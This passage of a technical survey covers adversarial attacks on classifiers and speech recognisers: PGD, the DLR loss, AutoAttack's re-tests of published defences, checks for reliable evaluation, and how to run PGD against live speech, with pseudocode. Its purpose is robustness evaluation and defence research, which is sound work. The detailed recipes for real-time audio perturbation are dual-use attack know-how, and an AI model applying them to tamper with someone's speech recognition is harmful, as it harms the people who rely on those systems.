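Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant.

Another remedy is to change the loss. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It doesn't flatten out when the model is confident, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

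DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

For logits of 10, 6 and 2, with the first class correct, the margin loss is −4 and the DLR is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes the margin loss to −400 but leaves the DLR at −0.5. On the defence with the vanishing gradients, APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. A targeted version of DLR reduced robust accuracy to 41.16%.

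Across 43 models, the loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy, the best of the six fixed PGD settings left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD left 54.00%. With DLR, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. An evaluator who has time for only one improvement to PGD on a classifier should try a second loss.

### AutoAttack and the re-tests

AutoAttack, also from Croce and Hein, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

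- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, aimed at the same number of classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that sends the model up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The combination matters because each attack alone overestimates robustness on some models. On its worst model, APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for targeted DLR.

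Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of them. One digit classifier's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The paper on one CIFAR-10 defence reported 31.4% robust accuracy, but the defence scored 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under APGD with DLR.

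In the exceptional case, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure. The original evaluation used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, so a careful PGD run with a lot of compute can match the ensemble.

They also tested nine randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each APGD step. For all nine, robust accuracy was lower than reported, and for seven it was lower by more than 10 points.

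### Checks to run on a PGD attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend many checks, and the eight below apply to almost any PGD run. The first three test whether the attack has converged. The other five come from the signs of hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues describe.

| Check | Expected result | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the loss against the number of steps | It rises, then levels off | It is still rising at the end, or jumps up and down |
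| Double the number of steps | The success rate stays the same | The success rate rises |
| Start from ten or more random points | The result barely changes | Extra starts keep finding new failures |
| Run FGSM at the same bound | PGD does more damage | FGSM does more damage |
| Increase ε in stages | The success rate rises each time | It stalls or falls |
| Remove the bound | The success rate reaches 100% | Some inputs survive |
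| Try a large number of random perturbations | They find no failures that PGD missed | They find new failures |
| Try transferred and gradient-free attacks | They rarely succeed where PGD fails | They do better than PGD |

For photographs with ε set to 8 on a scale of 255, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks usually converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, though one model needed a million. They see little reason to stop early, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can nearly always run 1,000. This reasoning applies to an attacker who has a complete recording and time to spare. Doubling the number of steps is an especially useful check on short runs, such as the ten-step runs in Chiquier and colleagues' speech experiments.

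PGD with a fixed step size can level off at a lower loss than APGD reaches, so a level loss curve does not prove that the attack is as strong as it can be. An evaluator should therefore vary the step size as well as the number of steps.

Increasing the bound is a good test because a working attack must succeed once the bound is large enough. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any picture into a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. For audio, an ε equal to the recording's peak lets the attacker set δ = −x, which leaves silence, and a recogniser that outputs nothing for silence has a word error rate of 100%. Under an ℓ2 bound, this becomes possible at an SNR of 0 dB. If PGD stops at 60% with a bound that large, the problem is with the attack.

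*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applies these checks to a published defence for image classifiers. In the defence's own evaluation, attack success stayed below 15%, though it should eventually have reached 100%, and several plots showed it falling as the bound grew. A new attack with an ε of 0.25 then reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

For a transferred attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest computing the perturbations on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a network whose designers added a new block to an existing robust model. Under AutoAttack, this network had 71.28% robust accuracy, compared with about 66.6% for the original model. When the testers also attacked it with APGD perturbations computed on the original model, its robust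 accuracy fell to 64.20%, below the original's.

The evaluator should combine attacks input by input instead of comparing their averages. When two attacks each fool half of the images, robust accuracy is 50% if they fool the same half and zero if they fool opposite halves. For speech, this means taking the highest word error rate for each recording across all runs.

As an extra test for randomised models, Carlini and colleagues advise first running PGD with the randomness fixed to a single value. If PGD still fails, the attack probably has a bug, and there is no point in averaging gradients until it works with the randomness fixed.

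A model can pass these checks even if its gradients are obfuscated. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of Athalye and colleagues' five signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, the network kept 60.60% accuracy under ten-step PGD with five restarts, compared with 50.94% without the noise. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that their list of checks is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the evaluator has to consider why a given defence might defeat a given attack.

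### Reading more into the path of an attack

PGD produces a series of losses and gradients, which some researchers have examined for evidence of how robust a model is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this idea on small classifiers of clothing images. One was adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and another at ε = 0.2, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Durgule recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images for each model.

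Durgule compares two models and concludes that similar loss curves can hide large differences in robustness. This may be true, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the robust accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. The average losses at the last step were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, while the robust accuracies were 8.35% for the first model and 68.24% for the second. At ε = 0.1 the robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar losses.

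Durgule's result on gradient directions holds up better. It uses the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At the first step, this averaged 0.758 for the model trained at the smaller bound and 0.198 for the model trained at the larger one, although the two were about equally robust to attacks at the smaller bound. A steady gradient direction is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model is robust.

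The study's preferred measure is the step at which each image is first misclassified. This is a useful convergence check because it can show whether new images are still being misclassified near the end of a run. As a measure of robustness, it depends on the step size and the starting point, and the share of images never misclassified in the 20 steps is the robust accuracy for one start. The models had also trained against 20-step PGD with the same relative step size as the test. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a model against the attack it was trained on tends to overestimate robustness, and Durgule suggests trying AutoAttack next.

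### Where PGD stands now

Plain PGD remains common during training, where speed matters. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses it on validation images after every pass through the training data to decide when to stop training. Its final evaluation uses AutoAttack and APGD with cross-entropy.

Evaluations of other systems may still use PGD alone, as Fox and colleagues did to compare LLaVA with Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama lost less accuracy, but this could be merely because PGD worked less well on it. A second type of attack would help rule that out. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a deliberately simple comparison that students can reproduce, uses FGSM and PGD. It treats basic preprocessing defences as only partial protection, which is sensible because FGSM adds little independent evidence to PGD.

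For image classifiers, AutoAttack has replaced PGD as the standard test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it as the basis of its leaderboard. The benchmark excludes models with randomness or an optimisation loop, since these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. It also accepts attacks designed for a particular model and records the lowest robust accuracy found.

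In April 2026, the best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ε = 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, while the model from Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%. Another model would have led with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but APGD with BPDA reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. That model has an added component that makes its activations sparser, and attacks using standard gradients evidently worked badly against it. By contrast, on the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a newer attack called MALT lowered the top model's accuracy only from 42.67% to 42.66%. AutoAttack seems to be nearly as strong as any known attack on ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, but less dependable on models with unusual components.

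*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection. At 8/255, AutoAttack changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, which would stop most such attacks in practice. But those perturbations were not designed to evade detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could include it in the loss, so a fair test would have to attack the classifier and detector together.

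AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to speech recognition. Its attacks are designed for models that give each input one label from a fixed list, but a recogniser produces a sequence of words. The DLR loss has the same limitation because it compares the scores of those labels. APGD's step-size rule needs only a loss and its gradient, so it works with CTC. Someone evaluating a recogniser still has to choose a second loss and a gradient-free attack, and run the checks by hand.

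## What changes when the input is still arriving

Offline PGD needs a complete recording to compute a perturbation, which the attacker then adds to that same recording. While someone is still talking, the attacker does not yet have the rest of the sentence, cannot change sound that the recogniser has already received, and needs time to compute the perturbation. Faster hardware would solve only the last of these problems.

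### Information, the past and computing time

Suppose an attacker has heard the first second of a four-second sentence. The gradient for the next audio sample depends on the rest of the sentence, but the attacker has neither its sound nor its words. The attacker can compute a gradient by running the model on the first second alone, but Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, warn that a model's predictions on partial input are unreliable and therefore a poor guide to how well an attack is going.

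If the bound is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the attacker needs to know how loud the next words will be, but can only estimate it. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), a study of live attacks on speech recognisers, estimated the loudness of three seconds of speech from the three seconds before. The median error in the resulting SNR was 1.3 dB, and one recording in ten was off by more than 3.4 dB. The main experiments used the true loudness, which a real attacker wouldn't have, so that every attack met the 20 dB limit exactly.

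Even with complete information, an attacker couldn't change input that has already arrived. By the time the attacker has the gradient for a word, the recogniser has received the word. Gong and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to mislead an automated trading system. They can try to move future prices, but they can't change the past prices that the system also uses.

One of Xie and colleagues' comparisons comes close to isolating this obstacle. They gave PGD the complete recording and the correct transcript, but let it change only a three-second window that began between one and five seconds into the recording. Word error rate rose from 2% to 17.0% for the earliest window and 11.6% for the latest. Part of the gap between the two windows arises because later windows require longer recordings, in which three seconds is a smaller share. Another attack reached 35.6% in the earliest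 window with less information, so this PGD run was weaker than it could have been.

The attacker can't change audio that has already arrived, and how much this limits the attack depends on the recogniser. If the recogniser finalises each word as it arrives, the attacker can't undo a word already transcribed correctly. If it waits for the end of the sentence, a perturbation to the last second of audio may still change how it transcribes the first.

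Computing time makes both problems worse. The speaker keeps talking while the attacker computes, so a perturbation computed for "nobody" may become stale and play over "understands" instead. Chiquier and colleagues say standard attacks fail on live speech because the signal has changed by the time the attack is ready. A computer that could run a million PGD steps in an instant would reduce the staleness, but it would still have only the first part of the sentence to work on. The attacker can use extra computing power to predict the coming words, as Xie and colleagues do with a language model, but the prediction can be wrong, and it doesn't let the attacker change what has already been said.

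### The perturbation as a function of the past

Gong and colleagues put these limits into one formula. With δ for the perturbation, which they call r, it reads

δₜ = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋d₋₁) for t > d + 1, and δₜ = 0 before that.

Here xₜ is the input at time t, d is the delay, and g is whatever procedure the attacker uses to turn past input into a perturbation. The delay includes the time to process the input and emit the perturbation.

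Suppose the delay is half a second and the audio has 16,000 samples per second, so d is 8,000. The perturbation two seconds into the sentence, at sample 32,000, can then depend on samples 1 to 23,999, or the first second and a half. Reducing d to zero would add the next half-second, up to sample 31,999, but none of the second half of the sentence. The −1 in the formula would remain because the attacker must choose δₜ before xₜ arrives, however fast the hardware.

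The zero at the start is a modelling choice. An attacker who has heard nothing can still play a universal perturbation, which is the same for every input. A live attack could begin with a universal one and switch to one tailored to the input once that is ready.

### Delay with unlimited computing power

Coding theorists have studied a similar problem and determined exactly how much a delay weakens the attacker. *Codes against Online Adversaries* (Dey, Jaggi and Langberg, 2008) considers a sender who transmits a message as a long series of symbols, and a jammer who may corrupt a fraction p of them. The sender adds redundancy so that the receiver can still recover the message. A stronger jammer requires more redundancy. The results hold even if the jammer has unlimited computing power.

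If a jammer knows the entire transmission in advance, the sender can use at most a fraction 1 − 2p of it to carry the message, or 60% when p is 0.2. A jammer who sees each symbol only as it is sent, but can react at once, imposes the same limit. In this wait-and-attack strategy, the jammer listens to the first part without interfering, works out what the message might be, and corrupts the rest accordingly.

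If the jammer reacts even one symbol late and can only add to the signal, the useful share rises to 1 − p, or 80% in the example. The sender can attach a check value to every symbol, and a jammer who doesn't yet know the symbol can't forge the matching value, so the receiver can spot and discard corrupted symbols. *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2012) cites a related result for streams of bits, in which a jammer whose delay is a fixed fraction of the message does no more harm than random noise.

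These results prove that a delay can weaken an attacker whose computations are instantaneous, but they don't show how much it weakens an attack on speech. The codes are designed to resist jamming and rely on symbols that the jammer can't guess, whereas speech isn't designed for this, and its next few milliseconds usually resemble the last few. With zero delay, Dey and colleagues' jammer sees the current symbol, while the attacker in Gong and colleagues' formula sees only up to the previous sample, though one sample makes almost no difference for audio at 16,000 samples per second.

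### Listening longer leaves less to change

The formula leads to what Gong and colleagues call a trade-off between observation and action. An attacker who acts from the beginning can change everything but knows nothing about the input. An attacker who waits until the end knows everything but has nothing left to change. Here is the trade-off for a four-second sentence when the attacker listens for a while and then plays one perturbation until the sentence ends:

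| Time spent listening | Share of the sentence heard | Left to change with no delay | Left to change with a 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 4 s | 4 s |
| 1 s | 25% | 3 s | 2.5 s |
| 2 s | 50% | 2 s | 1.5 s |
| 3 s | 75% | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| 3.5 s | 87.5% | 0.5 s | 0 s |
| 4 s | 100% | 0 s | 0 s |

The delay does not hinder the attack in the top row because the attacker prepared the perturbation in advance. In the rows from 1 to 3.5 seconds, the delay shortens the attack by half a second without giving the attacker any more information.

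*VoiceBlock* (O'Reilly, Bugler and colleagues, 2022) notes that Chiquier and colleagues' live attack leaves the first 2.5 seconds of speech untouched. This wait happens only once, so it takes up more than half of a four-second test sentence but only 0.4% of a ten-minute conversation. Tests on short, separate clips can therefore make a live attack look weaker than it would be in a long conversation.

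The attacker can also keep listening while the perturbation plays. With a half-second delay, the perturbation at 1.5 seconds depends on the first second of speech, and the perturbation at 3.5 seconds depends on the first three seconds. The perturbation therefore improves over the course of the sentence, as the attacker hears more of it.

Gong and colleagues tested this kind of attack on one-second voice commands. Their attacker could add five short bursts of noise, and a trained network kept revising its estimate of the best times to add them as it received more of the command. In one recording the estimates settled only after half of the speech, by which time the attacker had already used three of the five bursts.

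On average, though, acting early added little error. The bursts were 0.1135 seconds away from the moments chosen by a slow offline search, compared with 0.1091 seconds for the network's estimates when it had the complete command. Most of the error therefore came from the network's poor imitation of the search. The commands were single words from a list of ten, and the rest of a word may add little information once its beginning is clear. Waiting could help more with a sentence, where later words are harder to guess.

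### Sound in a room and sound in a channel

The severity of the obstacles depends on where the attacker is. In Gong and colleagues' scenario, a smartphone with a microphone and a loudspeaker sits near the device under attack. Speech travels directly through the air to that device, so the attacker can add sound to it but can't hold it back. All three obstacles therefore apply in full.

An attacker in a room could avoid having to perturb speech as it arrives by recording a command, perturbing it offline and playing it back later. Gong and colleagues argue that this has limited use. A device that suddenly speaks a command would make a nearby owner suspicious, however natural the command sounds, and if the owner is away, the attacker doesn't need to hide the perturbation. Replaying also doesn't help people keep their own conversations private, because the recogniser has already received the original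 speech.

Adding sound in a room also raises an alignment problem. According to *GhostPrefix* (2026), most attacks that add a perturbation to speech assume that the two line up, which fails in streaming and live capture. If a 1,000 Hz component of the perturbation arrives only half a millisecond late, the time sound takes to travel about 17 centimetres, it pushes the waveform opposite to the intended direction.

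The attacker's own noise may also drown out the speech that the attacker still needs to hear. Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker can't recover this speech, so their attacker listens first and then plays a single perturbation, as in the table above. This may be too pessimistic, because the attacker knows what the loudspeaker is playing and might be able to subtract it from what the microphone picks up, as speakerphones routinely do. In the coding problem, Dey and colleagues found that a jammer who can't hear the symbols being jammed is as powerful as one who can, because the wait-and-attack strategy never requires hearing and jamming at the same time.

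An attacker inside the channel is much better off. On a phone or internet call, software on the speaker's device can hold the audio for a moment and change it before sending it on. O'Reilly and colleagues built VoiceBlock for this setting, to protect callers from speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices. It uses a trained network rather than PGD. The network adjusts a filter many times a second, making some frequencies in the voice slightly louder and others quieter, instead of adding noise.

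VoiceBlock works on 16-millisecond frames, with a new frame starting every 8 milliseconds. For each frame, it waits until that frame and the next five are complete, which takes 16 + 5 × 8 = 56 milliseconds. The network can run without looking ahead, but O'Reilly and colleagues found that the extra frames made the attack stronger. They cite 130 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for a good call, and 25 or less as typical for an internet call in North America and Europe. Subtracting 25 and 56 from 130 leaves 49 milliseconds for computation and any other delays.

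The buffer's effect on each obstacle is very different:

- It removes the problem of the fixed past almost entirely. Every sample passes through the buffer before anyone else receives it, so the attacker can change the whole call from the first word. Only sound that has already left the buffer is out of reach.
- It removes very little of the missing information. The attacker now knows the current frame and the next few, but 56 milliseconds is 1.4% of a four-second sentence.
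- It doesn't reduce the amount of computation. It allows a short, fixed time for it, and a method that can't keep up with the speech will fall further and further behind.

VoiceBlock still worked well. A speaker recogniser that O'Reilly and colleagues used in training correctly identified the speaker in 99% of clean recordings and 3% of altered ones. For a recogniser not used in training, the figure fell from 96% to 35%. Both recognisers processed four-second utterances as a whole, while VoiceBlock's network had access to only a fraction of a second of upcoming sound. VoiceBlock also uses a sample of the caller's voice recorded in advance, and a person's voice changes much less from one second to the next than the words do, so a 56-millisecond buffer may be much less useful against a system that transcribes words.

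An attacker in the channel can also replace sound instead of only adding to it. In the coding problem with p = 0.2, this matters if the jammer's delay is less than 20% of the message. At a delay of 5%, the sender's useful share is at most 65% against a jammer who can replace symbols and at most 80% against one who can only add to them.

A longer buffer would provide more information. A ten-second broadcast delay could hold a complete sentence, and the attacker could then use offline PGD, as long as the computer kept pace with the speaker. *SpeechShield*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), uses a buffer to protect livestreams against voice cloning. The speaker's device cuts the audio into segments with a sliding window and perturbs each segment before sending it. Online PGD also uses a sliding window, but it adds the perturbation to later sound, while SpeechShield adds it to the same segment,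 which the device already has in full.

### Three meanings of "online"

A paper with "online" in its title could be about any of these situations. In "online PGD", and in Dey and colleagues' work on jamming, the word means that the attacker uses past input to disturb future input.

*ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) calls computation online if it happens after the attacker has obtained the input, and offline if it happens before. By this definition, ordinary PGD on a stored photograph is fully online and a universal perturbation is fully offline. Work on live speech nearly reverses these labels. There, PGD on a complete recording is the offline attack, while a universal perturbation is one of the few things an attacker can play live.

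ROOM reduces PGD's computing time by starting it from a pattern prepared in advance. The paper opens with the example of an attacker who hears the start of a command to Amazon's Alexa and predicts the rest. The algorithm, however, takes a complete image as its input, so its speed is not evidence that PGD can attack a sentence that someone is still speaking.

In *Online Adversarial Attacks*, Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) use "online" to describe the problem of choosing which inputs to attack as they arrive. Images pass by one at a time, for example from a car's cameras to its control system, and the attacker can tamper with only k of them, because each attack adds to the risk of detection. The attacker must decide on each image as it passes and can't go back. The attacker has the complete image before perturbing it, but doesn't know which images are still to come.

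This is a version of the secretary problem, a classic puzzle about an employer who interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The usual solution is to reject an initial group, use it to learn how good the candidates are, and then accept those who compare well with it. Mladenovic and colleagues' version, called VIRTUAL+, works as follows for large k:

1. Let a little over a third of the images pass, and list the k highest losses that the attack would have reached on them.
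2. Attack a later image if its loss is at least as high as the lowest on the list, and put the new loss in place of the lowest.
3. Stop after k attacks.

The attacker had no access to the target model, so it used a substitute model to compute both the perturbations and the losses. The next table shows the percentage of 1,000 attacks that fooled the target when the attacker chose the images at random or with VIRTUAL+. PGD ran for 40 steps.

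| Target model | FGSM, random choice | PGD, random choice | FGSM, VIRTUAL+ | PGD, VIRTUAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45.7 | 67.9 | 82.9 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.2 | 68.6 | 85.2 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet | 65.0 | 73.8 | 95.8 | 76.4 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2.1 | 1.9 | 12.7 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 32.5 | 38.7 | 91.7 | 94.2 |

PGD did better than FGSM on all three ordinary models when the images to attack were chosen at random, but FGSM did better on all three with VIRTUAL+. Mladenovic and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many PGD perturbations that reached a high loss on the substitute model but still failed on the target, which made the loss a poor guide to which images to attack. High-loss FGSM perturbations failed less often. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, PGD stayed slightly ahead.

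The random-choice figures for the ordinary MNIST models are unreliable, with margins of error of 31 points for FGSM and 18 for PGD. For PGD, random choice even beat selection using the target's true losses, which scored 49.6% and should be an upper limit. The reversal on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet doesn't depend on those figures.

FGSM's advantage came from choosing among complete images by their loss on a substitute model. An attacker with white-box access can compute the loss on the target model directly, so they don't need a substitute. The result therefore gives no reason to expect FGSM to beat online PGD on live speech.

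## Building an online version from a sliding window

To compare PGD with their own trained attack, Chiquier and colleagues needed a version that could run on live speech. Their online PGD treats a window containing the last few seconds of speech as a complete recording. The attacker runs PGD on that window, plays the resulting perturbation over the speech that comes next, then moves the window forward and repeats the process. They describe the method in one sentence, so anyone who implements it has to fill in several details.

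### The procedure

The schedule depends on the length of the window, the delay, and the length of perturbation that each run produces. Chiquier and colleagues' trained attack takes two seconds of speech as input and produces half a second of perturbation, which starts playing half a second later. The pseudocode below uses the same timing for online PGD, and also uses their ten steps, each 20% of the bound. An asterisk marks each line that involves a choice their description doesn't specify.

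```
W = 2 s       (window)
d = 0.5 s     (delay)
P = 0.5 s     (piece)

t = W
while the speaker keeps talking:
    x = speech heard from t − W to t
    y = recogniser's transcript of x                  *
    ε = 0.008 × peak of x                             *
    δ = 0                                             *
    repeat 10 times:
        g = gradient of the CTC loss at x + δ, given y
        δ = clip(δ + 0.2ε · sign(g), −ε, ε)
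    play the last P seconds of δ from t + d           *
    t = t + P, and wait until then
```

The first few runs then go like this:

| Run | Speech in the window | Time for computing | Perturbation plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2 s | 2–2.5 s | 2.5–3 s |
| 2 | 0.5–2.5 s | 2.5–3 s | 3–3.5 s |
| 3 | 1–3 s | 3–3.5 s | 3.5–4 s |
| 4 | 1.5–3.5 s | 3.5–4 s | 4–4.5 s |

The perturbation starts at 2.5 seconds and continues without gaps, as long as every run finishes within half a second. A four-second sentence gets three pieces of perturbation, which cover its last 1.5 seconds.

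The attacker's newest information is half a second old at the first sample of each piece and one second old by the end. With pieces of 0.1 seconds, it would never be more than 0.6 seconds old, but the attacker would have to start a new run every 0.1 seconds. If each run takes the full half-second, five must run at once.

### Choices left to the implementer

Chiquier and colleagues' appendix adds nothing about online PGD. Anyone who wants to reproduce their numbers should check the code and models linked from the project page before deciding the points below independently.

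PGD on a two-second window produces two seconds of perturbation, but only half a second of it can play. The pseudocode uses the last quarter because it corresponds to the most recent speech. Each sample then plays one second after the sound PGD computed it for. If the pseudocode used the first quarter, the delay would be 2.5 seconds.

PGD optimizes all four quarters of the perturbation together, so the last quarter may work only in combination with the other three, which are never played. The attacker can avoid this by holding the perturbation at zero in the first three quarters and optimizing only the last. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the last quarter is within the limit either way. Under an ℓ2 bound on the whole window, PGD might put nearly all of the energy into the last quarter or almost none, so the attacker has to apply the bound to that quarter alone.

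The CTC loss also needs a transcript of the window. Test recordings come with transcripts of whole sentences, but these have no timestamps, so the evaluator can't tell which words fall inside the window. The whole sentence may be too long to use instead, because CTC needs at least one frame per character and a two-second window at 50 frames per second has only 100 frames. A transcript of 150 characters can't fit, so its probability is zero, its loss is infinite and the gradient is useless. A shorter sentence may fit, but much of the attack then goes into making the recogniser less likely to output words that aren't in the window.

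The simpler way to get a transcript for the window is to run the recogniser on the clean audio and use its output. This works live and takes one extra forward pass. The edges of the window may cut through words, but the output still matches how the recogniser transcribes that stretch of sound. Another option is forced alignment, in which software matches a known transcript to the audio and estimates when the speaker said each word. Xie and colleagues faced a similar choice when they built a comparison attack that is given the words in the stretch of speech under attack, and they used the recogniser's output to avoid alignment errors.

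Starting each run from the previous perturbation instead of from zero helps less than the second and a half of overlap between windows might suggest. The attacker can shift that perturbation back by half a second to keep it aligned with the audio. But the part that will play is the last quarter of the new window, and the previous run did not compute a perturbation for it because that speech has only just arrived.

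The attacker could instead leave the perturbation where it is, so that the last quarter from one run becomes the starting point for the last quarter of the next. Each run would then take a perturbation that had worked on older speech and adapt it to new speech. After many runs, the perturbation might work tolerably well on anything this speaker says, which is what an attacker who can't hear the target needs. This is speculation, and the nearest evidence comes from still images. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, found that the gradients at successive steps of an attack on one image had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Their black-box attack carries its gradient estimate over from step to step. Under an ℓ∞ bound, it failed on 11.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for the best earlier attack, which estimated each gradient afresh. But an image barely changes between steps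 of an attack, whereas a speaker may say something quite different half a second later.

The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the attack uses clean speech or speech mixed with earlier perturbations. From the third run onward, the window includes sound over which the attacker has already played a perturbation, and from the sixth run it includes nothing else. A simulation can give the attack the clean recording, but a microphone in a room picks up both the speech and the perturbation. The recogniser also receives both, so an attacker who can separate them should compute the gradient on the mixture. The transcript y should still come from the clean speech. If it came from the mixture, the attack would treat already garbled words as correct and push the recogniser away from them, perhaps back towards the right ones.

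### Setting the bound for speech not yet heard

Chiquier and colleagues set ε from the peak of the input waveform. In online PGD, the perturbation lands on speech that comes after the window, but a live attacker has only the window to set ε from. Suppose the window peaks at 0.5, so ε is 0.004. If the speech in the next half-second peaks at 0.25, the perturbation is 6 dB louder relative to the speech than the attacker intended. If the speech peaks at 1, the perturbation is 6 dB quieter than the rule would have allowed. If the speaker pauses, the perturbation continues at full size with no speech to mask it.

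The same problem applies to energy when the limit is an SNR. Xie and colleagues estimated loudness, with no delay, from the previous three seconds of speech. Their median error was 1.3 dB, which changes the ratio of amplitudes by 16%. The error exceeded 3.4 dB in one recording in ten, and an error of that size changes the ratio by 48%.

Xie and colleagues consider these errors small next to a limit of 20 dB. That is reasonable for three-second windows, but the errors are probably larger for online PGD, because half a second of speech can be all vowel or all pause, while three seconds usually average over both. The half-second delay also separates the estimate further from its target.

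They also argue that a real attacker needs no exact estimate, because the attacker can set the loudspeaker's volume in advance. Their main experiments used the true loudness, so only one number per perturbation, its overall volume, came from the future, and the waveform's shape depended only on past speech. This is reasonable for comparing attacks over three seconds. With half-second pieces, it would help the attacker much more, because the perturbation would fade out in every pause as if the attacker knew the pause was coming.

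An evaluator who wants a strictly causal attack can estimate the loudness from the window and leave a safety margin. Lowering the perturbation by 3.4 dB, to 68% of its amplitude, would have kept at least 90% of Xie and colleagues' recordings within the limit. To first order, it would also have reduced the attack's effect on the loss by about a third. Under any rule, the whole recording is available afterwards, so the evaluator can report the SNR that each attack actually reached over the speech it perturbed.

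A smaller difficulty is keeping the samples in their valid range. Offline PGD clips x + δ to make the sum a legal waveform, but an online attacker doesn't yet know x. An attacker who mixes the signals digitally can keep the sum in range during mixing. Xie and colleagues pass it through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and the SNR stays within 0.15 dB of its target.

### How much force a stale perturbation keeps

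Online PGD finds a damaging perturbation for speech that has already ended. How much that perturbation damages later speech depends on how similar the gradients are for the two segments.

Let g be the gradient for the new speech and g′ the gradient for the old, and suppose that the loss is linear over the size of the perturbation. A fresh ℓ∞ perturbation uses the signs of g and raises the loss by

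ε · Σ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁.

A stale perturbation uses the signs of g′ but acts on the new speech, so it raises the loss by

ε · Σ sign(g′ᵢ) · gᵢ.

Each sample adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss if its old and new signs agree and subtracts ε|gᵢ| if they disagree. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, derive the same sum for an attacker who has to guess the signs of a gradient, and guessing them from old speech is a special case.

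If all the entries of g have the same size and a share p of the signs agree, the stale perturbation keeps a share

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

of the fresh one's effect. Half a second of audio at 16,000 samples per second has 8,000 samples. If 60% of the signs agree, 4,800 samples raise the loss and 3,200 lower it. The difference is 1,600 samples' worth, or 20% of what a fresh perturbation would achieve. At 50% agreement the effects cancel, and the stale perturbation does no more than random noise of the same size. Below 50% it makes the recogniser's job easier.

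The assumption of equal sizes is pessimistic if large gradient entries are more likely than small ones to keep their signs. Suppose instead that each pair of old and new entries follows a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The share kept is then sin(π(p − ½)), which also equals the correlation between the two gradients.

| Signs that agree | Share kept, entries of equal size | Share kept, normally distributed entries |
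|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 20% | 31% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 80% | 95% |

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that gradient entries were fairly similar in size on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Speech may be different, because a recogniser's output could depend heavily on a few moments. If so, the simple formula can overestimate or underestimate how much of its effect a perturbation keeps. For example, if four entries have sizes 1, 1, 1 and 5 and only the largest has changed sign, three quarters of the signs agree, so the formula predicts that the perturbation keeps half of its effect. In fact the loss falls by 2ε, whereas a fresh perturbation would have raised it by 8ε.

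### Where the linear estimate breaks down

A small increase in loss can still cause many errors. Ilyas and colleagues gave a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values in each ImageNet photograph the correct gradient sign and gave the rest random signs. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. By the formula, such a perturbation has a fifth of the effect of one with every sign correct. A single step at ε = 0.05 still made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images.

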